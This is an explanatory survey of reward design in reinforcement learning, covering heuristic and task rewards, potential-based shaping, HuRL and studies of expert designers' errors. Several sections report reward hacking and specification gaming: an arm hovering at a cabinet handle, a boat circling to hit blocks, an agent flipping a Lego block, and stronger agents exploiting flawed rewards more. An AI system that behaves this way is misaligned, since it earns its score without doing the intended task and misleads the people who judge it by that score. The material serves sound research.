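# How much reward-design skill matters in reinforcement learning

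## Task rewards, heuristic rewards and the ways they go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Reward design is the job of writing the rule that produces the reward. Many researchers never do it, because the standard benchmarks come with rewards already written. But Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that in a real application, the choice of reward can decide whether the project works.

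### How an agent learns from reward

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training changes that rule. For a robot arm, the state might consist of joint angles and object positions, and the actions might be motor commands. The policy might be a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs the commands.

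The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. The algorithm multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)], where r(s_t, a_t) is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t.

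This set-up is attractive because the designer only has to be able to score attempts at the task, not know how to do it. This is also why an agent can end up better at the task than its designer. However, the designer controls behaviour only indirectly, through a sum of rewards over many steps.

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, is a training algorithm in wide use in robotics, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced it. It works in rounds. The current policy runs for a fixed number of steps, often in many simulated copies of the environment at once. For each action the algorithm estimates an advantage A, meaning how much better things went than a learned forecast for that state had predicted. It then makes actions with positive advantage more probable and actions with negative advantage less so. The risk is overshooting, since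 data from the old policy are a poor guide to a very different new one. PPO therefore computes the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where "clip" holds ρ inside the band. With ε = 0.2, the objective offers no gain from making a good action more than 20 per cent likelier in one round. After several passes over the batch, the algorithm collects fresh data and starts again. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. (A single task, in which a two-legged "half cheetah" runs, pulled the second figure below zero.)

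### Why one reward is seldom enough

The task reward defines success. It is often 1 for success and 0 otherwise, though for a walking robot it may be the distance covered. The task return J is the expected total task reward.

A reward of 1 at the end of a long task measures success accurately but is hard to learn from. An untrained policy moves mostly at random, so it may never succeed. Every run in the batch then gets the same reward of 0, which gives PPO no evidence that any action is better than another. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) illustrates this with a task in which the agent sees a row of n bits, flips one per step, and receives −1 every step until the row matches a target. Standard algorithms fail once n exceeds about 40, because a row of 40 bits has roughly a trillion settings and the agent never receives any reward except −1.

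The rarity of reward is only a rough guide to a task's difficulty. In a small maze-like environment, *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) removed unrewarded transitions one at a time. This raised the share of transitions that carried a reward, but random exploration reached the exit less often. Difficulty also depends on how long and narrow the path to the reward is.

The usual remedy is a heuristic reward, also called a shaping reward: a denser, hand-written signal that guides learning towards the task. Its expected total is the heuristic return H, and a policy trained on it alone is a heuristic policy. Some of these rewards are elaborate. The robot-simulation benchmark Isaac Gym includes a task, FrankaCabinet, in which an arm must open a cabinet drawer. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, print its code. The task reward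 is one line: 1 once the drawer position passes 0.39. The heuristic reward has six weighted terms:

- the closeness of the gripper to the handle
- the alignment of the gripper with the drawer
- a bonus for having one finger on each side of the handle
- the closeness of each finger to the handle
- how far the drawer has opened
- a penalty on large motor commands

The reward function also adds three bonuses as the drawer passes successive positions, and it replaces the whole sum with −1 if a finger moves too far past the handle.

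Most practitioners then train on a weighted sum, J + λH, where the reward weight λ sets how much the heuristic reward H counts relative to the task reward J. Roy writes that any reward should let the agent learn efficiently and lead it to the intended behaviour, and that these two demands often conflict. In the weighted sum, H is meant to make learning efficient and J to produce the intended behaviour, but whether this works depends on λ.

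### A robot arm and a cabinet door

In a simplified cabinet task with invented numbers and no discounting, an episode lasts at most 100 steps and ends early if the door opens. One policy moves the gripper to the handle and hovers there until the episode ends at step 100. It earns 0.9 of heuristic reward per step, 90 in total, and no task reward. A second policy pulls the door open at step 40. Pulling takes the gripper through less tidy positions, so this policy earns 0.5 of heuristic reward per step, 20 in total, plus a task reward of 1.

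Under J + λH, hovering scores 90λ and opening scores 1 + 20λ, so hovering scores higher when λ exceeds 1/70, or about 0.014.

| Reward weight λ | Hovering | Opening the door | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 1.02 | opening |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.20 | opening |
| 0.02 | 1.80 | 1.40 | hovering |
| 1 | 90 | 21 | hovering |

A weight of 1 on the heuristic reward is about seventy times too large, although it looks like the neutral choice. The reward looks reasonable at any single moment, since a door-opening arm should be near the handle, but it causes trouble when added up a hundred times. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that experts, too, tend to judge each state and action by itself, while the algorithm maximises the total.

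The threshold also depends on the episode length and the size of the success reward. If episodes last 200 steps, hovering earns 180 and the threshold falls to 1/160. If success earns 10 instead of 1, it rises to 1/7. Discounting at γ = 0.99 alone has little effect, moving it to about 0.017. The designer cannot calculate the threshold in advance, because that requires knowing the total rewards of behaviours the agent has not found yet. So people search for λ by training repeatedly. Lee and colleagues tried a range of weights on three simulated robot tasks and found that the results of J + λH were sensitive to the weight in all three.

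Keeping λ under the threshold makes opening the door the better policy, but training may still not find it. An arm that has learned to hover loses reward whenever it fumbles at the handle, and it may fumble many times before it first opens the door. Hovering is then the sort of artificial local optimum that *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) lists among the risks of dense rewards. But if λ is very small, the heuristic reward may be too weak to help.

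### Reward hacking

The hovering arm is a case of reward hacking because it scores high on the written reward without doing what the author wanted. The cabinet example shows how formal definitions of reward hacking differ.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) compare the true reward with a proxy, the reward that the agent optimises. They call the pair hackable if the two rewards rank any two policies in opposite order. H gives hovering 90 and opening 20, while J gives hovering 0 and opening 1, so they are hackable. If the comparison covers every randomised policy, a pair avoids being hackable only when one reward is constant or both rank all policies alike. Almost any useful heuristic reward is therefore hackable, so the label alone cannot separate good heuristic rewards from bad ones.

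*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking relative to a reference policy: it occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy earned. By that definition, the hovering arm is hacking only if the reference arm sometimes opened the door. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking by whether the proxy far exceeds the true reward at any single step. That suits a proxy meant to copy the true reward, but it fits hints badly, because even the arm that opens the door collects 0.5 a step for 39 steps on which the task reward is 0.

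A heuristic reward can also limit an agent's task performance without any reward hacking. Lee and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that should walk fast. A term that rewards a human-like gait may keep it from finding a faster, stranger one. The robot would still walk, but its task return would be lower than it could be.

### What the skill consists of

The designer has to choose which quantities the reward measures. Leaving something out is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot cleaning three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse outcome above a better one, but a reward that counts only the attic ranks a clean attic (worth 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (worth 2). Substituting a proxy for the quantity that matters is riskier. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia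 and Steinhardt (2022) replaced commute time with average speed in a traffic simulation, and the larger of their trained networks kept the car it controlled from merging onto the highway. The many cars already on the highway kept their speed, so the average stayed high even though the car on the ramp was stuck.

Each term also needs the right sign. Two of the twelve graduate students who wrote cabinet rewards for Lee and colleagues got the distance term backwards, so the arm earned reward for moving away from the cabinet. The terms also need the right relative weights. Bad weights can go unnoticed for a long time and then cause errors after a small change in the problem. In the cleaning example, suppose the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 and the designer writes 1, 1 and 1. The robot will then choose the attic and bedroom (really worth 2.5 together) over the kitchen alone (really worth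 3). If the kitchen were really worth 2, the same reward would rank those two options correctly.

Anticipating exploits is a different ability, because a reward can favour hovering even when every term is sensible, correctly signed and roughly in proportion. It takes some intuition for what an optimiser will find, which experience with weak agents may not provide. Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards, saw true performance fall in five, and found that more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. A backwards sign will usually show up in the first video of the trained arm, but an exploit may not appear until someone uses a bigger network or trains for longer.

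Last, somebody has to say what counts as success, and errors there have different consequences from all the others.

### A bad hint and a bad measure of success

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes one failure of each kind. In the video game Coast Runners, the designers wanted a boat to finish a race quickly and added a reward for hitting green blocks along the course, but the boat went round in circles hitting the same blocks. In a Lego task, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, but the agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

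The boat had a bad heuristic reward, but finishing the race was still a sound measure of success, and anyone who checked it would have seen the boat fail. The Lego agent's task reward was itself bad. The agent succeeded by the only measure available, and giving that measure more weight would have made flipping more attractive.

Most technical remedies for poor reward design use the task reward as a check on the heuristic one. HEPO, the training method of Lee and colleagues, requires the trained policy to earn at least as much task return as the heuristic policy. This check can stop an arm from hovering, but it can't detect a flipped block, because the flip also earns task reward.

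In practice, the distinction between task and heuristic rewards is blurry, because designers put some of their actual goals in the heuristic reward. The FrankaCabinet task reward doesn't depend on how the drawer opens. Only the heuristic reward, H, contains the penalty on large motor commands and the override, which is meant to prevent "bad style" according to a comment in the code. If a designer wants the arm to move gently, that part of the goal is only in H, and a method that treats H as a disposable hint may discard it.

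### Who counts as a non-expert

A programmer with ten years' experience who has never trained an agent will probably get the signs of the reward terms right but may well miss the hovering problem. A robotics student may know about hovering but lack the time to tune six weights. A lay person may know exactly what a well-opened drawer looks like but be unable to express that in code.

Studies use "non-expert" for people with different backgrounds and tasks. In Lee and colleagues' study, the non-experts were the twelve graduate students, whose proficiency in machine learning and robotics varied and who all wrote reward functions. In *Interactive Explanations* (2021), they were 13 students and staff new to reinforcement learning, eight of them from computer science, who repaired the behaviour of a Super Mario bot. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they rated an agent's behaviour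 and did not write rewards. "Expert" is used just as loosely. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the expert data came from the paper's own authors, so the gap between expert and user partly reflects who had practised with the interface. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) recruited 14 robotics experts to design driving rewards.

Studies of reward design differ as much in the tasks they set as in the people they recruit. Participants in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) only moved sliders that set a reward's parameters, which tests how well they scale the terms but not how well they choose them. If novices do well with sliders or ratings, that isn't evidence that they could have written the cabinet reward.

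The most direct test of how much skill matters would have different people write heuristic rewards for the same task reward, training algorithm and computing budget, then compare the task returns. Repeating the test with another training method or a design aid would show how much either one reduces the differences. Errors in the task reward need a separate test with a different measure of success, because the task return is calculated from the faulty reward.

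## What theory guarantees when the heuristic reward is poor

Judging a reward by the task return that a given learner reaches with it is an old idea in the theory. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used it to define the best reward, and the search for that reward became known as the optimal reward problem. Their designer has a measure of success F, which they compare to an animal's reproductive fitness, and can give the agent any reward r from a set ℛ. The optimal reward is

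r* = argmax_{r ∈ ℛ} E_M E_{τ ∼ A(r), M} [F(τ)]

The learner A trains on r in an environment M, producing a history τ that F scores. The formula averages this score over possible histories and over the environments the agent might face. For a single task where the policy is judged after training, F is the task return J.

Under the formula, r* need not look like F. Singh and colleagues found that even simple problems have a range of rewards that lead to better results than the natural task reward, because learners are limited. An agent that could try every policy would need no hints, since no other reward can lead to a higher J than J itself. On the row of 40 bits, for example, the reward of −1 per step would be enough with unlimited attempts, but not with a million. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) therefore framed reward design as a problem about "bounded agents".

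So whether a reward is good depends on the algorithm, network and training budget, and part of the designer's skill is knowing the learner. Tuning a reward too closely to one learner leads to reward overfitting. The formula also takes F, the measure of success, as given, so it doesn't help if F is badly chosen.

### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist extra reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, because it gained reward while riding towards the goal and lost none while riding away. Bahrpeyma (2026) writes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this failure motivated the best-known theorem in the field, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999.

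Their method is potential-based shaping. The designer writes a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising each state looks. When the agent moves from s to s', it receives the bonus γΦ(s') − Φ(s) on top of the task reward. This bonus is generally positive when the agent moves to a more promising state and negative when it moves back.

The proof that this is safe takes a few lines. Over a run of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

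[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it, the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on, leaving only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The γ^T Φ(s_T) term is zero if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, and it shrinks to zero in an endless task with bounded Φ and γ < 1. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the best. This property, called policy invariance, holds for any such potential, including one made of random numbers.

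Designers can easily overlook the condition that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode. In the undiscounted cabinet example, suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 9 where the arm hovers and 5 where the arm is when the door opens. If the condition isn't met, hovering until time runs out earns 9 and opening the door earns 5 + 1 = 6. Setting the final potential to zero changes these totals to 0 and 1. Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with showing that violating the condition changes the solution the learner converges to.

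The theorem also has a converse. Among bonuses that depend only on the transition, no other form is safe in every possible environment, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it. Most hand-written heuristic rewards don't have this form, including per-step bonuses like the one that kept the arm hovering. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a bonus given only once, for reaching a milestone, can change which behaviour scores best. According to *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022), practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly write rewards that may be biased.

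### A corridor with a good potential and a reversed one

In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor with a wall on the left and an exit on the right. Each step moves it one cell left or right, except that stepping left from cell 1 leaves it in place. Stepping right from cell 5 earns a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the best achievable returns from cells 1 to 5 are 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

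A designer who knew these numbers could use them as the potential, or could get the sign wrong and use their negatives.

| | Task reward only | Good potential | Reversed potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step right, cells 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step left into the wall, cell 1 | 0 | −0.07 | +0.07 |
| Step left, cells 2 to 5 | 0 | −0.14 to −0.19 | +0.14 to +0.19 |
| Step right into the exit | 1 | 0 | 2 |
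| Total for walking straight to the exit | 0.66 | 0 | 1.31 |
| Total for staying at the wall forever | 0 | −0.66 | 0.66 |

Walking to the exit beats staying at the wall by 0.66 in every column, as the theorem guarantees. But with the reversed potential, every step left gives more reward than a step right until the agent reaches cell 5.

A crude agent illustrates how much this can slow learning. Suppose that, until it first reaches cell 5, it takes the step with the higher immediate reward 90% of the time and a random step otherwise. If both steps give the same reward, it chooses at random. On average it reaches cell 5 in about 4 steps with the good potential, 20 with the task reward alone and 150,000 with the reversed potential.

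Real algorithms are less easily misled, because they also estimate future rewards and gradually learn that loitering gains nothing overall. One such algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a table of estimated returns for every state and action. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that adding the bonus to Q-learning has the same effect on behaviour as starting the table's estimates at Φ(s), provided the rule for choosing actions ignores a constant added to every estimate in a state. The good potential therefore starts the table with an accurate value for each cell, while the reversed one puts the lowest value next to the exit. The agent can correct these estimates only by visiting the cells, and the low values near the exit make it less likely to go there.

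Policy invariance gives an unskilled designer little protection. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrary amount, because the theorem concerns only the best policy, not the time needed to find it.

### Shortening the horizon with a heuristic

Potential-based shaping doesn't make full use of a good hint either. In the corridor with the good potential, an agent that looked only one step ahead would behave perfectly. But a standard algorithm can't detect this, so it still estimates the long-run consequences of each action.

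Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, or HuRL, shortens the problem as well as changing the reward. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start from a function h(s), which is a guess at the best achievable return from each state. They then train on the altered problem

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − μ)γ E[h(s')], with discount μγ

The mixing coefficient μ lies between 0 and 1. (Cheng and colleagues write it as λ, but it is different from the reward weight.) At μ = 1 the agent solves the original problem. At μ = 0 it looks one step ahead and relies on h for everything after that. For values in between, it uses its own experience for the near future and h for the rest. A discount of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps, since 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Setting μ = 0.95 cuts that to about 17 steps, and μ = 0.5 cuts it to about 2. HuRL starts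 with a low μ and raises it during training, so the influence of h fades.

Unlike a potential, a bad h can change which policy is best. If h holds the correct values in the corridor, walking to the exit is best at every μ. If h holds the negatives of those values, staying at the wall is best when μ is below about 0.56, and walking to the exit is best above that.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the final policy's shortfall from the best task return is the sum of regret, which comes from solving the altered problem imperfectly, and bias, which comes from solving the altered problem instead of the real one. A lower μ shortens the problem, which makes the regret easier to reduce with a fixed amount of data, but it can increase the bias if h is poor. This is the usual bias-variance tradeoff in statistics.

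If h is within ε of the true values in every state (after adding a suitable constant), their simplest bound limits the bias to at most ε(1 − μγ)²/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 and μ = 0.5, this is about 2,550ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound becomes useless once h is off by more than 0.04. At μ = 0.95 the factor is about 35, and h can be off by almost 3 before the bound becomes useless, but a hand-written guess about a robot is unlikely to be that accurate in every state.

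A less demanding condition is that h be improvable, which Cheng and colleagues define as max_a {r(s, a) + γE[h(s')]} ≥ h(s) in every state. This means that h never exceeds the value given by one step of lookahead, so it cannot overvalue dead ends. The value function of any policy is improvable, however bad the policy. When h is improvable, the remaining bias depends mainly on how far h underestimates the states along the best policy's path.

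Improvability alone isn't enough, because how h ranks the states matters too. The reversed corridor heuristic is improvable, since it underestimates every cell, but it still points the wrong way. In a ten-state chain, Cheng and colleagues compared heuristics built from the returns of a random policy and a short-sighted policy. The random policy earned less from the starting state, yet it gave the better heuristic, because its values rose and fell along the chain in the same pattern as the true ones. HuRL found the best policy at μ = 0.5 with that heuristic but not with the other. This is fairly good news for non-experts, since a designer can supply a useful h without knowing how to do the task well.

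### How much exploration an accurate hint saves

HuRL saves data by shortening the horizon. Gupta and colleagues instead studied how much data is saved by never exploring parts of the environment that the hint can rule out. Their measure is also called regret, but it means the total task return lost over T episodes, compared with playing the best policy from the start.

The algorithm is a modified version of UCBVI, which explores by adding a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. The designer supplies Ṽ(s), an estimate of the best achievable return V*(s), and a factor β such that V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state. If Ṽ never exceeds V*, then β = 1 means Ṽ is exact, and β = 2 means it may be as low as half of V*. The algorithm uses Ṽ to scale its exploration bonuses, so it explores less in states where Ṽ is low. It also caps its own estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s).

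The cap is what removes states from the search. Suppose the best policy earns 0.8 from a junction, and a wrong turn leads to a region that the hint values at 0.3. Once the capped value of the wrong turn is below 0.8, the algorithm stops taking it after a limited number of tries, and it stops visiting every state that can only be reached that way. The limit grows with β² divided by the square of the gap. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and taking the largest value of Ṽ as 1, the figures are:

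| β | Cap on the wrong turn | Gap below 0.8 | Scale of the limit on visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.9 | none | no limit from the hint |

The resulting theorem bounds the regret with a leading term, ignoring logarithms, of L·β·Ṽ_max·√(n·k·T), where L is the episode length, Ṽ_max the largest value of the hint, n the number of states the hint cannot rule out and k the number of actions. Ruling out half the states lowers this term by 29%, and ruling out 99% of them divides it by ten. A less accurate hint has a higher β, which increases the term both directly and by raising the caps, which leaves more states to explore.

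Since β has to cover every state, one bad mistake can spoil an otherwise accurate hint. If the designer underestimates a single state by a factor of three, β must be at least 3 for every state, and the wrong turn in the table is no longer ruled out. A hint of zero for a state with positive value breaks the assumption at any β. If the designer sets β too low, the cap can fall below the true value of a good state, and then the proof no longer applies. To avoid guessing β, Gupta and colleagues let the algorithm choose among several candidate values during training. In their simulations this worked about as well as knowing β in advance, although results got worse as β grew.

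Experiments in small mazes also tested the theory, using hints made by multiplying the true value of each state by a random factor. Hints with β of 1.2 and 1.5 did about equally well, and very large values of β hurt performance. In an open grid, performance barely suffered until the hint was very poor, but in corridors, where only a few paths lead to the goal, poor hints along those paths slowed learning a lot. The hints helped most in a maze where the agent started in the middle and half of it was irrelevant.

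These hints were noisy copies of the right answer. People make more systematic errors, such as reversing a sign or forgetting a whole stage of the task, which the maze experiments don't test. The theorem also assumes a finite table of states, known rewards between 0 and 1, and an algorithm built to use the hint in a particular way. These assumptions don't describe PPO training a neural network on J + λH, so the formula can't predict how many extra samples a robot arm needs when a student writes its reward.

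### The best possible policy and the policy that training finds

Bahrpeyma's review finds many more results about when shaping leaves the best policy unchanged than about when it helps. That guarantee also leaves out much of what happens in practice. Adding a constant to every potential should make no difference in theory, but Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that it measurably changed how well potential-based shaping worked with neural networks. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, reports gridworld tests in which one potential-based scheme drove a learner to a policy with no reward and another improved the same learner's safety and task performance.

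Some theorists have recently tried to limit the damage from bonuses that aren't potential-based or that change during training. Bahrpeyma describes one such method, ADOPS, proposed by Forbes and colleagues (2025). It takes any bonus and corrects it at each step, using the learner's estimates of what each action is worth in task reward. If an action looks worse than the policy's average on the task, the correction lowers its bonus until the action is no longer attractive overall. The best policy then stays the best, provided that training settles on a stable policy. However, an agent that has never earned any task reward has nothing to base those estimates on, and designers most need a heuristic reward in that situation.

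Lidayan and colleagues (2025) allow the potential to depend on the agent's whole history. If the potential is bounded and only rises over training, then for any tolerance ε, the policy's task return eventually stays within ε of the best possible. The argument uses the same cancellation as before. A bounded potential that only rises must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on it can give a bad policy only a small advantage. But the result doesn't limit how long this takes, and a project with a fixed computing budget may end first.

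*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) bounds the regret after a finite number of episodes. One part of the bound grows with the square of the potential's size, so an inflated potential weakens the guarantee, though the potential can't exceed the episode length. Like the bound of Gupta and colleagues, this one applies to a specific exploration algorithm.

For someone with a fixed budget, the useful comparison is between policies that training can actually produce. Lee and colleagues argue that policy invariance doesn't address this comparison, because it doesn't ensure that the trained policy outperforms one trained on J or H alone. Cheng and colleagues saw an example in their robot simulations, where HuRL sped up learning but potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping. HEPO's policy improvement constraint instead uses the heuristic policy as its baseline, which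 anyone with the heuristic reward can train and measure.

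## How expert designers work and where they err

Most practitioners design rewards by trial and error, also called iterative reward design, rather than relying on rewards that come with proofs. They write a reward, train an agent on it, inspect the behaviour and revise the reward. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 22 of them (92%) had refined their most recent reward this way.

The respondents worked in the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies or at two US research universities, and all had designed a reward in the past year. Half had most recently worked on a robotics task. Fifteen began with a reward that someone else had written, fifteen relied on intuition about how the agent would learn, and only ten began with a performance objective for the task. Respondents could give more than one answer.

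To check their rewards, 18 respondents watched the agent after training and 15 plotted a performance metric. Only 2 scored example runs, even though this can be done by hand without training an agent. In the cabinet example, adding up the reward for one run of hovering and one of opening the door is enough to expose the problem. Thirteen respondents had seen performance level off too low and changed the reward in response, and seven had caught the agent exploiting a loophole.

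### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 experts, who each had an hour to train an agent in Hungry Thirsty, a grid game that Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced in 2009. Food is in one corner and water in another, with some walls in between. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent isn't thirsty, and it prevents hunger for one step. Thirst returns with 10% probability at each step, and only drinking at the water ends it. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task return is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

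Each participant designed a reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. They could choose the task reward itself, which is 1 when the agent is fed and 0 when it is hungry. They also picked the training algorithm and its settings, choosing from PPO, A2C and DDQN, which are all standard methods that use neural networks. The software plotted both the task return and the return from the participant's own reward, so participants could see whether the agent was succeeding.

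The 30 participants came from four US research universities. They were 17 PhD students, 7 advanced undergraduates, 5 research master's students and a postdoctoral researcher. People counted as experts if they had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each participant received $40, and those who produced the ten best agents received a $10 bonus. The first 12 struggled on a 6×6 grid, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 a 4×4 grid.

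Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. All three algorithms could learn the game from the task reward alone, but 97% of participants added hints.

Booth and colleagues then tested whether each submitted reward described the task correctly. They computed the best policy for that reward, using the participant's discount factor, and checked whether it earned as much task return as the best policy for the task reward. 83% of the rewards passed with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed with them in opposite corners. The 16 of 30 that failed with opposite corners were invalid task specifications, so even a perfect learner would have ended up with the wrong behaviour in some layouts.

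With only 30 people, the 95% confidence interval for that 53% runs from about 36% to 70%. The one-hour limit was also tight, since a full training run took 3 to 11 minutes in Booth and colleagues' own experiments. Designers with a week might have caught more of their mistakes, but they would normally face a much harder job than choosing four numbers.

The study had no novices, so it can't show how much the experts' training helped them. But it does show that experts don't reliably write good rewards, which matters for any experiment that judges non-experts' rewards against an expert's.

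### Judging one step at a time

Most participants (83%) chose their reward values by ranking how good each situation was. Participant P25 reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. P25 then assigned 1 to fed and not thirsty, 0.3 to hungry and not thirsty, −0.35 to fed and thirsty, and −1 to hungry and thirsty. Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

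A simplified version of the game shows why. In this version, thirst always returns ten steps after the agent drinks, and drinking before then has no effect. Under one policy, the agent walks to the food, eats until thirst returns, then walks back and spends a step drinking. Under the other, it stays at the water, where it is always hungry but thirsty on only one step in eleven. On the 4×4 grid, the walk between food and water takes 3 steps in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest.

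With a 3-step walk, the agent spends 3 steps of each commuting cycle hungry but not thirsty, 7 steps fed and 4 steps hungry and thirsty. With a 9-step walk, these numbers are 9, 1 and 10. The table gives the totals over 200 steps for the task reward, P25's reward and the reward of another participant, P23, who chose 1, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.05 for the same four situations.

| Policy | Task reward | P25's reward | P23's reward |
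|---|---|---|---|
| Commute, 3 steps apart | 100 | 56 | 119 |
| Commute, 9 steps apart | 10 | −63 | 50 |
| Stay at the water | 0 | 36 | 90 |

Commuting always earns more task reward, but under both participants' rewards it scores higher only when the food is close. When the food is far away, the agent earns more by collecting a small reward at the water on nearly every step than by walking a long way for a single meal. Booth and colleagues found the same pattern in an exact calculation for the real game, where P23's reward worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite corners.

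The size of the error is hard to judge by eye. If P23's other numbers stay the same, the reward for being hungry but not thirsty must be below about 0.71 when the food is 3 steps away and below about 0.06 when it is 9 steps away. A value of 0.5 that works at 3 steps is therefore about eight times the limit at 9 steps. Eight of the twelve layouts put food and water in adjacent corners, so a designer could easily train a few agents and see nothing wrong.

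While working, P23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. P23's final submission still included such a reward. Only 30% of participants mentioned reward accumulation, and P23's case suggests that knowing about it isn't enough without calculating the totals.

Designers can make the sums easier by choosing a reward whose total has a plain meaning, as Knox recommends in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. If an agent should reach a goal quickly, a reward of −1 per step adds up to minus the time taken, so the agent maximises it by arriving as soon as possible. A reward of 1 for each step towards the goal, though it sounds as sensible, lets the agent collect reward by going round in circles, as Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist did.

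Non-experts also seem to pay little attention to how reward accumulates. Booth and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Knox and Stone that found this in non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback. The two studies used different tasks, so they can't show which group makes the error more often, but experience doesn't eliminate it.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

A reward can describe the task correctly and still work well with only one learner. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats some alternative in the set-up (algorithm, settings and environment) where the designer tested it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of set-ups. The optimal reward problem already implies that the best reward depends on the learner, but it doesn't show how much.

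To measure this, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 versions of the Hungry Thirsty reward, with ten agents per version and 2,000 episodes per agent. They repeated the experiment with different discount factors and with different learning rates (the learning rate sets how much each new experience changes the agent's estimates). Each time, they ranked the rewards by the task return agents collected over all of training. They also ranked 107 of the rewards participants had written, using four algorithms and 5,000 episodes.

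They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Change between the two rankings | Rewards | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
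| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C to DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN to Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C to Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A τ of 0.07 means that, ties aside, about 54% of reward pairs ranked in the same order at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Even between PPO and A2C, the two most similar algorithms, only about 62% of reward pairs kept their order.

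Some rewards performed very differently depending on the discount factor. One gave the agent 0.1 when it was fed and not thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 repeated runs, agents trained on this reward were fed for an average of about 6 of the 200 steps in an episode when the discount factor was 0.99, and about 47 when it was 0.8.

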